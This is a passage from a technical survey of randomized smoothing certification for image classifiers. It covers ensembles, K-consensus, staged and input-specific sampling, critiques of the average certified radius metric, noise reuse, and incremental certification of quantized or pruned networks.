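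### Ten networks or ten times the samples

With ten networks and 100,000 noise samples, a certificate takes a million forward passes. A single network could use the same number of passes to evaluate a million samples. Horváth and colleagues compared the two on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5.

| Training | Networks | Samples | ACR | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.75 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
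| Gaussian | 1 | 100,000 | 0.535 | 22.0% | 6.6% | 0% |
| Gaussian | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.552 | 22.4% | 7.0% | 3.8% |
| Gaussian | 10 | 100,000 | 0.648 | 29.8% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 100,000 | 0.708 | 36.0% | 16.4% | 0% |
| Consistency | 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.752 | 36.4% | 17.8% | 14.6% |
| Consistency | 10 | 100,000 | 0.756 | 38.6% | 19.8% | 0% |

The ensemble is clearly the better use of the passes with Gaussian training, but with Consistency training the two average certified radii (ACRs) are almost equal. The ensemble certifies more images at every tested radius up to 1.75, while the million samples raise the largest possible radius from 1.91 to 2.17, which lengthens the certificates of images that were already easy. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) criticizes ACR, and these nearly equal scores are a good reason for caution because they don't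 show the difference between the two effects.

A user with a budget of 100,000 passes could draw only 10,000 samples from an ensemble of ten networks. By the formula of Seferis and colleagues, the smaller sample reduces the radius by about 3% on average, but by 16% for an input with full agreement. Gaussian-trained networks should still certify a larger radius as an ensemble. For the other two methods, the ensemble adds between 1% and 7%, so the net effect could be a gain or a loss.

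Replacing one large network with several small ones can avoid the extra computation. At σ = 0.25, an ensemble of three Gaussian-trained ResNet-20 networks reaches an ACR of 0.486, compared with 0.450 for one ResNet-110, and has 47% as many parameters. Based on the reported timings, certifying 500 images takes about 2.5 hours with the three small networks and 4.1 hours with the large one. With Consistency training, it takes five small networks to match the large one, and certification then takes the same time.

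### Cheaper and more varied members

Training ten networks also takes a lot of computation. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024) get several ensemble members from one network in *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble*. They train the network on noisy sequences with about a tenth of the time points set to zero. For certification, they fix five patterns of zeros and average the network's outputs over all five. The variance ratio has the same form as for separate networks. On one data set of chlorine measurements, training took 275 seconds, compared with 1,338 for five networks. Certification still needs five passes per noise sample, so the method saves only training time.

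The masks also change the classifier, which can raise or lower the ACR. With a convolutional network at σ = 0.4, they raised the ACR on the chlorine data from 0.243 to at least 0.532, compared with 0.361 for five separate networks. On a set of simulated control charts, they lowered it from 0.902 to 0.808 or less.

Another option is to mix training methods. Horváth and colleagues found that combining a SmoothAdv and a Consistency network raised the ACR to 0.572, 5% above the better of the two. Adding a third, weaker network, trained with MACER, lowered it to 0.567. Liu, Hoang and colleagues extended the variance analysis to such mixtures in *Promoting Robustness of Randomized Smoothing* (2023). At σ = 0.5, combining two SmoothAdv networks with one trained by their method, AdvMacer, reached 0.783, while three AdvMacer networks reached 0.772. At σ = 0.25, the three AdvMacer networks did better.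 Mixing helps when it adds networks whose errors are less correlated and whose margins are about as good.

The danger in averaging networks is a weak member with small or negative margins, which lowers the average margin. Liu and colleagues warn that averaging can fail if the covariance between networks exceeds the largest variance of any single network, but this can't happen because a covariance is never larger than the greater of the two variances.

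The other proposal is to give the better network more weight. At σ = 0.25, one AdvMacer network had an ACR of 0.554, two with equal weights had 0.572, and two with optimised weights had 0.576. Certification took 8.9 seconds with one network, 18.0 with equal weights and 26.3 with optimised weights, so optimising the weights added 8.3 seconds and improved the ACR by less than 1%.

The guarantee also may not hold with the optimised weights, because they depend on noisy copies of the image under test. If the user computes them once per image, as the reported time suggests, an attacked version of the image gets different weights and so a different base classifier. The smoothing theorem doesn't cover this case, because it compares two inputs under the same base classifier. Fixing the weights in advance for all images avoids the problem.

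### Stopping when the first networks agree

K-consensus reduces the number of passes per noise sample. The user ranks the k networks by their accuracy on separate noisy images. For each noise sample, the procedure runs the first K networks in that order. If all K return the same class, it returns that class and skips the others. If they disagree, it runs the rest and averages all k logits.

The certificate remains valid because the ranking and the stopping rule together determine one answer for any noisy image, so they define a base classifier. The certificate applies to the smoothed version of this classifier, which may differ from the smoothed full ensemble because the skipped networks could have outvoted the first K. A user must therefore keep the same ranking and K for prediction, and can't adjust them for each image.

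If the networks agree early on a share q of noise samples, each sample takes qK + (1 − q)k passes on average. Horváth and colleagues measured the following for ten Consistency-trained ResNet-110 networks on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25.

| K | Early agreement | Passes per sample | Measured speed-up | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.8% | 3.1 | 3.25 | 0.576 |
| 3 | 79.7% | 4.4 | 2.29 | 0.581 |
| 5 | 74.2% | 6.3 | 1.59 | 0.583 |
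| 10 (full ensemble) | – | 10 | 1 | 0.583 |

With K = 5, the ACR stays the same to three decimal places. With K = 2, the procedure keeps 81% of the ensemble's advantage over a single network with less than a third of the computation.

A small ensemble can match the ACR of a large one that uses K-consensus, with fewer passes per noise sample. With 50 Consistency-trained ResNet-20 networks, setting K = 2 makes certification 6.5 times faster and gives an ACR of 0.544, using close to 8 passes per noise sample. Running three networks of the same kind on every sample also gives 0.544, using exactly 3 passes and requiring 47 fewer networks to be trained. K-consensus is therefore useful when a large ensemble already exists, but it is a weak reason to build one.

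### Testing one radius in stages

The staged test, which Horváth and colleagues call CERTIFYADP, is for the fixed-radius task, so it checks whether p_A reaches the threshold Φ(r/σ). It samples in s stages of preset sizes.

1. Draw 100 noise samples and take the most frequent class as the guess.
2. In each stage, draw fresh noise samples and count the votes for the guessed class.
3. Compute a lower confidence bound on its probability with failure probability α/s. If the bound is at or above the threshold, certify r and stop.
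4. In every stage but the last, also compute an upper bound with failure probability β/(s − 1). If it is below the threshold, abstain and stop.
5. Otherwise go on to the next stage. If the last stage doesn't certify r, abstain.

The stages usually use 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 samples, and both α and β are 0.001. Each lower bound then has a failure probability of 0.00025. For r = σ, the threshold is 0.841, and the test simplifies to these rules.

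| Stage | Fresh samples | Certify if the guessed class gets | Abstain if it gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 96 votes or more | 70 votes or fewer |
| 2 | 1,000 | about 88% or more | about 80% or less |
| 3 | 10,000 | about 85.4% or more | about 82.9% or less |
| 4 | 120,000 | about 84.5% or more | anything less |

An input with 99% agreement will almost certainly pass in the first stage. One with 80% agreement is usually still undecided after the first stage, has about an even chance of being decided in the second, and will almost certainly fail by the third. Only inputs within about 1.3 percentage points of the threshold are likely to need the fourth stage.

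### Why the staged test keeps the guarantee

Suppose the true probability p of the guessed class is below the threshold for certification at r. A stage can issue a false certificate only if its lower bound on p exceeds p. Each stage has a preset size and uses fresh samples, so this happens with probability at most α/s. By the union bound, the probability that at least one of the s stages issues a false certificate is no more than the sum of the stages' probabilities, which is at most s · α/s = α.

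This is the same pointwise guarantee that CERTIFY gives, at the same α. The argument still holds if the first 100 samples lead to the wrong class, because that class's true probability is also below the threshold.

By the same reasoning, the chance of abstaining early on an input whose p_A does reach the threshold is at most β. This bound doesn't cover the last stage, where an input just above the threshold may still fail to be certified. CERTIFY has no such bound. An early abstention means that p_A alone isn't enough for the smoothing theorem to rule out a successful attack within r, however many samples the user draws. It doesn't show that such an attack exists.

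Splitting α makes each stage slightly stricter. The first stage of the example requires 96 votes instead of the 95 that would be enough with the full α. For the same reason, the last stage needs more samples than CERTIFY uses. Reaching the same maximum radius with α/s as with α takes n(1 + ln s / ln(1/α)) samples, which is about 120,000 for n = 100,000 and four stages.

Giving every stage an equal share is simple but not the most efficient choice. Voráček later measured an average of 1,976 samples per CIFAR-10 image for the staged test at radius 0.5, against 531 for a test that can stop after any sample. The staged test also discards the votes from earlier stages. The union bound would allow a user to pool them, because the running totals of samples are also fixed in advance. An input that goes through all four stages uses 131,200 samples, 31% more than under CERTIFY.

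### How much the stages save

Horváth and colleagues ran the staged test on 500 images from each data set. The table gives results for ten ResNet-110 networks with K = 5 on CIFAR-10, and for three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet. The saving is the reduction in noise samples relative to CERTIFY with 100,000 samples, where each sample counts once regardless of how many networks process it.

| Data and training | r | σ | Settled in stages 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 | Fewer samples by a factor of |
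|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 0.25 | 0.25 | 84.8 / 10.2 / 4.2 / 0.8% | 55.2 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian | 0.25 | 0.25 | 76.4 / 17.2 / 4.4 / 2.0% | 28.8 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 0.50 | 0.25 | 20.8 / 69.8 / 6.4 / 3.0% | 18.1 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 0.75 | 0.25 | 27.4 / 8.8 / 55.2 / 8.6% | 5.7 |
| CIFAR-10, Consistency | 1.00 | 0.50 | 41.2 / 47.0 / 7.8 / 4.0% | 14.8 |
| ImageNet, Consistency | 0.50 | 0.25 | 21.2 / 75.0 / 3.0 / 0.8% | 43.0 |
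| ImageNet, Consistency | 3.50 | 1.00 | 65.4 / 7.4 / 3.2 / 24.0% | 3.1 |

The 29-fold saving in the second row means about 3,480 samples per image. Every image needs 200 samples, 100 to choose the class and 100 for the first stage. Averaged over all images, the second stage adds 236 samples, the third 640 and the fourth 2,400. The fourth stage accounts for more than two thirds of all the sampling, although only ten of the 500 images (2%) reach it.

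This makes the largest factors sensitive to a few images. In the 55-fold case, four of the 500 images reached the last stage. In a separate run of the same ensemble without K-consensus, three did, and the saving was 67-fold. Most of that difference comes from a single image. A range of 50 to 70 describes the saving more fairly than either number, though a different set of images could fall outside it.

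The savings shrink in steps as r grows relative to σ. Even if all its samples agree, the first stage can't certify a radius beyond 1.41σ, the second beyond 2.40σ, the third beyond 3.15σ, or the fourth beyond 3.81σ. Certifying an input therefore takes at least two stages at r = 2σ and at least three at r = 3σ. In the last row of the table, r is 3.5σ, so every certificate needs the 120,000 samples of the fourth stage. The earlier stages can still reject inputs quickly, and in that row they reject most of them.

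Multiplying the stage size by a large factor each time saves many more samples than increasing it in equal steps. For one Gaussian-trained network at r = σ = 0.25, stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 reduced the number of samples by a factor of 20.4. Stages of 30,000, 60,000, 90,000 and 120,000 reduced it by a factor of only 3.1, because even the easiest input needed 30,000 samples. Two stages, of 1,000 and 110,000, reduced it by a factor of 10.3, and five stages by a factor of 24.3. Running time fell about as much as the number of samples, so the small first batches caused no noticeable delay.

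With the quicker test, the share of images correctly certified stayed within about half a percentage point of CERTIFY's, or two images out of 500.

The next table compares the number of forward passes used by an ensemble and a single network, for Consistency training on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25. The numbers for staged tests are calculated from the reported savings and agreement rates.

| Networks and procedure | Passes at r = 0.25 | Certified accuracy | Passes at r = 0.75 | Certified accuracy |
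|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, CERTIFY | 100,100 | 65.8% | 100,100 | 46.4% |
| 1, staged | 2,950 | 66.0% | 18,800 | 46.4% |
| 10, CERTIFY | 1,001,000 | 70.4% | 1,001,000 | 51.6% |
| 10, staged, K = 5 | 14,600 | 70.4% | 98,900 | 52.0% |

Horváth and colleagues point out that certifying an ensemble with the staged test can take less computation than certifying a single network with CERTIFY. It takes one-seventh as much at the smaller radius and about the same amount at the larger one. But when the single network also uses the staged test, the ensemble takes about five times as much computation. The ensemble certifies 4 to 6 percentage points more of the images, a gain that the single network could not achieve with more samples.

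### No larger radius

The staged test checks only one radius, r, which the user chooses in advance, and either certifies the input at r or abstains. An input that passes at r = 0.25 might be robust to twice that distance, so the results can't be used to compute an average certified radius (ACR).

All the lower bounds hold at once with probability at least 1 − α, so a user could report slightly more than the test returns by including the radius σΦ⁻¹(L) from the stage where the test stopped. If the test stops after 100 unanimous votes, this radius is 1.41σ, well below CERTIFY's maximum of 3.81σ.

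A user could also rerun the whole test at larger radii, but a user who tries ten radii and keeps the largest that passes must run each test at α/10 to keep the overall error at α.

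## A sample size chosen for each input (2021–2022)

The staged test stops once it has an answer for one preset radius. A user who wants the largest radius for each input has no such stopping point, because more samples nearly always increase the radius slightly. *Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, by Chen and colleagues, proposes input-specific sampling for this case. The user states how much certified radius they are willing to give up compared with using the full 100,000 samples, and the method finds the smallest sample size for each input that stays within this limit.

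### Two ways to limit the loss

Let R(n, p) be the radius that CERTIFY returns when exactly a share p of n noise samples agree on the top class, and let N be the maximum budget. Chen and colleagues define two measures of what a smaller sample loses:

- absolute decline = R(N, p) − R(n, p)
- relative decline = (R(N, p) − R(n, p)) / R(N, p)

For a given limit, the smallest sufficient n depends only on p, σ, α and N, so the user can compute a table of sample sizes once, on a fine grid of p, and use it for any network and data set. The following entries are for σ = 1, α = 0.001 and N = 100,000.

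| Vote share p | Radius at 100,000 samples | Samples for an absolute limit of 0.05 | Samples for a relative limit of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0 | 90,000 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 4,000 | 26,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.83 | 4,800 | 6,400 |
| 0.9 | 1.26 | 6,300 | 4,400 |
| 0.95 | 1.62 | 8,500 | 4,100 |
| 0.99 | 2.29 | 17,500 | 5,700 |
| 0.999 | 3.00 | 40,000 | 13,000 |
| 1 | 3.81 | 82,000 | 47,000 |

Under the absolute limit, the sample size rises with p, because the radius is most sensitive to the bound when p is close to 1. The first entry is zero because the full budget would give this input a radius of only 0.01, which is less than the user is willing to lose. The method abstains on any input with a vote share below about 0.525.

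The relative limit is also strict for inputs with a tiny radius, since 5% of that radius is a very small decrease. It uses 90,000 samples to keep a radius of 0.01 from shrinking by 0.0006, a trade-off few users would want. The main experiments use the absolute limit.

Park and colleagues describe input-specific budgeting as giving fewer samples to easy inputs and more to ambiguous ones. A test at one fixed radius does this, but the absolute limit does the opposite.

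### From a pilot to a sample size

The user doesn't know p_A in advance, so the method first estimates it from a pilot sample of 1% of the maximum budget.

1. Draw 1,000 noise samples and take the most frequent class.
2. Compute a two-sided Clopper-Pearson interval for its probability, with failure probability α/2 at each end.
3. Look up the sample size for both ends of the interval and take the larger one.
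4. Draw enough further samples to reach that size.
5. Compute the lower bound and the radius as in CERTIFY, but from all the samples, including the pilot.

Suppose 990 of the 1,000 pilot samples agree, σ = 1, and the absolute limit is 0.05. The interval for p_A runs from about 0.975 to 0.997. The table gives about 11,700 samples for the lower end and 29,000 for the upper end, so the procedure draws another 28,000. If 99% of the full sample also agrees, the certified radius is 2.26, compared with 2.29 for 100,000 samples.

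The loss is 0.03 instead of the permitted 0.05 because the method chooses the sample size for the least favourable value of p_A in the interval. Someone who knew that p_A was 0.99 would need only 17,500 samples. A larger pilot would narrow the interval but would require more samples for every input. If every pilot sample gets the same class, the interval extends to 1 and the procedure uses 82,000 samples.

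Chen and colleagues prove that the chosen sample size keeps the absolute decline within the limit with probability at least 1 − α, and that no smaller size would do so for every p in the pilot's interval. Both results use the definition of decline above, which assumes that the vote share equals p_A exactly, but the share varies in a real run. For p_A = 0.99 and 17,500 samples, chance typically moves the radius by about 0.025 in either direction, so an individual certificate can lose more than the limit. The paper's measured maximum declines match the limits to two decimal places, which suggests that they were calculated from the formula rather than obtained by comparing separate runs.

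### Results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Chen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images on one RTX 2080 Ti, using networks trained with the Consistency method at σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. With 100,000 samples per image, this took 962 minutes. They compared input-specific sampling with a uniform cut, which gives every image the same smaller sample, and matched the running times of the two methods.

| σ | Method | Average samples | Minutes | Largest decline | ACR |
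|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Input-specific, limit 0.05 | 33,000 | 317 | 0.05 | 0.794 |
| 0.5 | Uniform | 33,000 | 317 | 0.14 | 0.770 |
| 0.5 | Input-specific, limit 0.10 | 22,100 | 213 | 0.10 | 0.775 |
| 0.5 | Uniform | 22,200 | 213 | 0.19 | 0.752 |
| 1 | Input-specific, limit 0.05 | 26,000 | 250 | 0.05 | 0.958 |
| 1 | Uniform | 26,000 | 250 | 0.35 | 0.917 |
| 1 | Input-specific, limit 0.10 | 19,200 | 185 | 0.10 | 0.943 |
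| 1 | Uniform | 19,400 | 186 | 0.43 | 0.903 |

At σ = 1 and a limit of 0.05, certification is 3.8 times faster than with the full budget. For comparison, *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* reports an ACR of 0.982 for a Consistency-trained ImageNet network at the same σ with 100,000 samples. If the two networks are equivalent, input-specific sampling loses about 2% of the ACR and the uniform cut loses about 7%.

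The method can also increase the ACR while using the same average number of samples. With a maximum of 500,000 samples, a limit of 0.10 and σ = 0.5, it used about 95,000 samples per image on average and reached an ACR of 0.839, compared with 0.815 when every image received 95,000 samples.

On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues report even larger speed-ups, and again a higher ACR than the uniform cut at similar running times.

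The results are less favourable when measured by certified accuracy. These are the shares of ImageNet images certified at σ = 1 with an average of 26,000 samples.

| Radius | Input-specific, limit 0.05 | Uniform |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.6% | 41.0% |
| 0.5 | 36.8% | 37.2% |
| 1.0 | 31.8% | 32.6% |
| 1.5 | 28.0% | 28.0% |
| 2.0 | 24.0% | 24.0% |
| 2.5 | 20.2% | 20.0% |
| 3.0 | 17.4% | 16.6% |
| 3.5 | 13.4% | 0% |

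At radii up to 1.0, input-specific sampling certifies two to four fewer images out of 500. Images with small radii get about 4,000 to 6,000 samples instead of 26,000, and the method abandons a few of them after the pilot. At radii between 1.5 and 2.5, the two methods' counts differ by at most one image.

The difference at radius 3.5 is large because 26,000 samples can't certify a radius above 3.46, even with a unanimous vote. Input-specific sampling gives its easiest images about 82,000 samples, which raises the maximum to 3.76. Adding 0.30 to the radius of 13.4% of the images would raise the ACR by 0.040, and the actual difference is 0.041. Nearly all of the advantage therefore comes from these images, which use roughly 40% of all the samples.

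### What the average certified radius rewards

Input-specific sampling moves samples from hard inputs to easy ones, which raises the average certified radius (ACR). *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* argues that researchers should stop using ACR, for reasons that go beyond sampling.

One problem with ACR is that a useless classifier can score well. On a data set with two equally common classes, a classifier that always returns the same class is right half the time, and all its noise samples agree. As the sample size n grows, its certified radius grows without limit, and so does its ACR. The paper compares it with a classifier that has p_A = 0.9 and the right answer on every input. At σ = 1 and α = 0.001, the constant classifier has the higher ACR with 50 samples (0.565 against 0.544), the lower one with 100 (0.750 against 0.756), and the higher one again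 with 200 (0.913 against 0.909). It stays ahead beyond 200 samples. Because the ranking of two classifiers can depend on the sample size, ACR is unreliable for comparing methods with different sample budgets.

Another reason is that ACR weights easy inputs heavily. Raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.7σ to the radius, about as much as raising p_A from zero to 0.76. An input with p_A below one half contributes nothing, so a training method can neglect it without lowering ACR.

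The paper tests whether neglecting hard inputs is enough to get a high score. Its training procedure discards the hard images partway through, shows the network images with large radii more often, and searches for noise that still causes errors on easy images. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 1, this reached an ACR of 0.844, compared with 0.815 for the best earlier method and 0.534 for Gaussian training. However, only 42.0% of images had a correct certified answer at radius zero, compared with 51.5% for Gaussian training, so a user could reasonably prefer the Gaussian-trained network despite its much lower ACR.

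The paper's survey of 13 publications lists input-specific sampling among the works that claim a leading result without improving certified accuracy at every radius. The ImageNet figures agree. But this criticism is less serious for a sampling method than for a training method, because the base classifier stays the same. Easy inputs gain radius only by using samples that would otherwise go to hard ones, and at radii up to 1.0 the hard inputs lose less than one percentage point of certified accuracy.

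The paper recommends replacing ACR with the distribution of p_A over the test set, estimated with many samples. This distribution can't distinguish between two ways of sampling from the same classifier, because p_A doesn't depend on how the user samples. The paper also recommends certified accuracy at each radius, which can distinguish between them. By that measure, input-specific sampling is worth using only if radii of about 3σ and above matter. For smaller radii, a uniform cut in sample size is simpler and certifies about as many images.

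Three of the same researchers later reported certified accuracy at each radius instead of ACR. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) choose a noise level for each input and leave the sample size fixed. This needs another proof, because an attacked image might get a different noise level and so a different smoothed classifier. They use a second smoothed network to choose σ and certify that its choice stays the same within the radius, which raises the time per CIFAR-10 image from 14.1 to 22.6 seconds. Choosing n for each input needs no such proof, because the sample size affects the estimate of p_A, not the smoothed classifier.

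### The pilot's votes count twice

Choosing n for each input doesn't in itself weaken the guarantee, but Chen and colleagues' published algorithm uses the pilot's votes to help choose n and then includes them in the count. The Clopper-Pearson guarantee requires a fixed n, so it doesn't strictly apply. The two propositions don't resolve this, because they concern how much radius the user loses, not the chance that L exceeds the true probability.

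A coin-tossing example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that a coin is fair, and that a false certificate is a lower bound above one half on the probability of heads. With α = 5%, this takes 5 heads in 5 tosses or at least 10 heads in 13. If the user fixes the number of tosses in advance, the chance of a false certificate is 3.1% for 5 tosses and 4.6% for 13, so both are within the limit. Now let the first 5 tosses serve as a pilot:

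- If the user stops after 5 heads and otherwise continues to 13 tosses, the chance of a false certificate is 6.6%, which is above the limit.
- If the user continues to 13 tosses only after 5 heads and otherwise stops, the chance is 1.1%.

The first rule keeps a pilot sample that is favorable by chance, but allows another try if the pilot is unfavorable. The second rule draws more samples to reduce the effect of chance in the pilot.

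With a relative limit, input-specific sampling behaves like the first rule for most values of p_A below 0.95, because a better pilot leads to a smaller sample. With an absolute limit, it behaves like the second, so the error tends to fall. Both effects are small. Under a normal approximation with a pilot of 1,000 samples, the error rate changes by a few percent of α, so a rate of 0.001 would rise to about 0.00105 at worst.

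Using the pilot to choose the class has a larger effect, because the pilot samples are also included in the final count. CERTIFY avoids this problem by choosing the class in a separate first round. At σ = 1 with an absolute limit of 0.05, an input tied between two classes gets about 3,900 samples, a quarter of them from the pilot. The class that leads in the pilot therefore starts the final count with an advantage, and the chance of a false certificate is nearly 2α.

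Another problem with the algorithm as printed is that it returns the class that led in the pilot but computes the bound from the votes of whichever class leads in the full sample. These are almost always the same class, but when they differ, the certificate combines one class's label with another's radius. At the same settings, an input with p_A = 0.53 and a single rival would get a wrong certificate about 7 times in 1,000, which is seven times the permitted rate. This may be only a notation error. Chen and colleagues released their code, so users can check whether it counts votes only for the class it returns.

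These errors either affect inputs with a radius close to zero or shift the error rate slightly, so they hardly change the published averages. They matter to a user who relies on the stated α for each input, including inputs chosen by an adversary, who could look for near-ties.

The simplest fix is to leave the pilot samples out of the final count. The pilot determines the class and the sample size, and fresh noise samples drawn afterwards are independent of both. The Clopper-Pearson bound is then valid for every possible outcome of the pilot, and therefore valid overall. This restores CERTIFY's guarantee and adds only 1,000 samples to an average of 26,000, or about 4%.

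*Double Down on Defense* (2026), which certifies perceptual hashes (short fingerprints for recognising known images), keeps the two sets of samples separate, like CERTIFY. Zargarbashi and colleagues likewise tune a threshold with one set of noise samples and validate it with another. They point out that both steps can use the same images because only reusing the noise causes bias.

A user could also keep the pilot's votes and divide α among all the sample sizes that the table can return. But with eight possible sizes, an easy input would need about 30% more samples for the same radius, so discarding the pilot takes fewer samples overall. Voráček calls the original allocation a heuristic and instead proposes a confidence sequence, which stays valid when the user keeps every sample and stops sampling as soon as the interval is short enough.

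## Reusing noise between inputs and between models (2022–2024)

All the methods described so far compute each certificate from scratch. A user who certifies 500 images draws 500 separate sets of noise, and must certify all 500 again after compressing the network. Reusing work between images saves almost no forward passes, but reusing it between versions of a network can save most of them, because two versions usually predict the same class for the same noisy image.

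### One set of noise for every image

Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, added the same set of noise vectors to every test image because their noise was slow to generate. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding noise to a pixel value introduces a rounding error, and a classifier can use the pattern of these errors to recognise the original value. For a classifier that Voráček and Hein built to do this, the standard procedure at σ = 0.5 certifies a radius of 1.26 around a single pixel of brightness 210/255, although a black pixel 0.82 away gets the other class. To prevent such false certificates, they round every noisy pixel to a fixed grid and draw the rounded values directly, using random integers. On the ordinary networks they tested, this changed certified accuracy by at most about one percentage point.

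They timed the procedure on one Tesla V100 graphics card.

| Seconds per image | CIFAR-10, 100,000 samples | ImageNet, 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard noise | 9.82 | 8.65 |
| Rounded noise, new for each image | 31.70 | 129 |
| Rounded noise, one set loaded from disk for each image | 10.47 | 12.36 |
| Rounded noise, each batch applied to all images in turn | 9.87 | 8.67 |

Sharing the noise removes nearly all the extra time spent generating it, but certification is still no faster than with standard noise. The same noise added to a different image produces a different input, so the network has to run again. On ImageNet, sharing saves 120 seconds of noise generation per image, but each image still requires all 10,000 forward passes.

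Each certificate keeps its guarantee when images share noise, because the noise is still random and independent of any one image. For 500 images at α = 0.001, the expected number of false certificates is at most 500 × 0.001 = 0.5, whether or not the images share noise, since expected values add even when events are dependent. As Voráček and Hein note, though, the failures are no longer independent, so one unlucky set of noise samples can cause false certificates for many images at once.

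With separate noise, the chance of at least one false certificate among the 500 is at most 39%, and the chance of five or more is below 0.02%. With shared noise, the average number of false certificates is still at most 0.5, but the failures can occur together. The chance of five or more could be as high as 10%. In the most extreme case, all 500 certificates are false with probability 0.001 and none are otherwise. The correction that subtracts about one percentage point from certified accuracy assumes independent failures, so it doesn't apply to a test set with shared noise. As a compromise, a user could draw new noise for every 50 images, which would add about 0.4 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and limit the effect of any one noise set to 50 certificates.

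Reusing noise also makes certification vulnerable to an adversary. The pointwise guarantee covers an adversary's input only if the adversary chose it without knowing the noise. Someone who learns a fixed set of noise vectors can search for an image on which those vectors give too many votes to one class. Zargarbashi and colleagues avoid this in their method by drawing new noise for every query. Sharing noise is therefore reasonable for evaluating a fixed test set but risky in a deployed system.

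### What a certificate implies about a nearby image

Certification would need fewer forward passes if it could reuse one image's votes for another. This is possible to a limited extent because, by the smoothing theorem, p_A can't change abruptly between neighbouring inputs.

The limit comes from the same worst case as the theorem itself, a linear classifier. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), the paper that introduced SmoothAdv training, shows that Φ⁻¹(p_A) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. For an input x′ at distance d from x, this means

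p_A(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A(x)) − d/σ).

Applying σΦ⁻¹ to both sides shows that the radius at x′ is at least the radius at x minus d. This also follows geometrically, because a ball of radius R around x contains a ball of radius R − d around x′. No better rule holds for every classifier. Cohen and colleagues show that the certified radius is exact for a linear two-class classifier, so moving a distance d straight towards its boundary reduces the radius by exactly d.

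Suppose that σ = 0.5 and the lower bound on p_A at x is 0.99, so the certified radius is 1.16. A copy of the image at distance 0.2 then has a p_A of at least 0.973 and a certified radius of at least 0.96, without any new samples. The failure probability doesn't grow either, because if the bound at x is correct, the certificates for all its neighbours are correct too.

Other images are almost never close enough for a useful transfer. Making every pixel one brightness level lighter moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.22 and an ImageNet image by 1.52, which is more than many certified radii. Sensor noise alone can make two consecutive video frames differ by that much. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) measured distances between images of different classes, after removing duplicates. The smallest distance among 10,000 CIFAR-10 images was 3.61, far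 beyond CERTIFY's limit of 1.91 at σ = 0.5. At σ = 1, where the limit is 3.81, even a unanimous vote would leave a radius of only 0.20. Images of the same class can be closer, but a useful transfer needs a near-duplicate.

Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10 test images and 10% of CIFAR-100 test images have duplicates in the training set. Even if all these pairs were close enough and the user had already certified the training images, transfer would avoid sampling for only one CIFAR-10 test image in 30. A network trained on the class counts of earlier inputs can be applied to images further from those inputs, but it predicts their counts without proving a bound on them.

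Transfer has a more practical use within a single certificate. Rounded noise works best when the input lies on a grid, which most measurements don't. Voráček and Hein suggest rounding such an input to the nearest grid point, certifying that point and subtracting the distance between the two from the certified radius. With 3,072 values and a grid spacing of 1/1000, the distance is at most 0.028. They give 0.055, twice what their formula yields, but either value reduces the radius only slightly.

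In *Double Bubble, Toil and Trouble*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2022) use transfer in the opposite direction. They search near an image for a point whose certified ball covers a larger radius around the image than the image's own certificate does. Their full method enlarged the certificates of more than 80% of images from Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, by 5% on average. With exact probabilities, a single neighbour can't produce such a gain, because the inequality above keeps its radius minus d at or below the original image's radius. The gain has to come from sampling error, from joining several balls, or from the limits on pixel values. The search draws a new sample at every point it tries, so it adds forward passes.

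### From an old network to a new one

Engineers often modify a trained network to make it faster or fit it on a small device. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, and pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. The original network's certificates don't apply to the modified network, and an engineer may want to compare a dozen modified versions before choosing one.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (Ugare, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) uses the old network's certificates to certify the new network with fewer samples. The idea comes from software verification, where tools recheck only what a change to the code affects. For a given input x, the method estimates the disagreement probability ζ, which is the chance that the old and new networks return different classes for the same noisy copy of x.

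Suppose that the old network returns class A with probability p_A. The new network can fail to return A only if the old network also failed to return A, or if the two networks disagreed. Its failure rate is therefore at most (1 − p_A) + ζ, which means that

p_A(new) ≥ p_A(old) − ζ.

The user already has a lower bound L on the old network's p_A. Given an upper confidence bound U on ζ, the new network's certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(L − U), provided that L − U is above one half. This holds for any two networks with the same classes.

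### Why estimating disagreement takes few samples

Replacing one unknown probability with another saves samples when the new one is closer to 0 or 1. The standard error of a proportion p estimated from n samples is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as p approaches 0 or 1. For the same standard error, a proportion of 0.005 needs one fiftieth of the samples that a proportion of 0.5 needs. Ugare and colleagues calculate that reaching an error of 0.5% at 99% confidence takes 216,900 samples if the true probability is 0.5 and 41,500 if it is 0.05.

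For most modified networks, ζ is much smaller still. With 1,000 noise samples per input, the average upper bound for quantized networks was between 0.006 and 0.01. These values mostly reflect the sample size, because even if the networks agree on all n samples, the upper bound at a failure probability of 0.001 is about 6.9/n, or 0.007 for 1,000 samples. Averages this low mean the networks disagreed on few or none of the samples, so a larger sample would have given a smaller upper bound.

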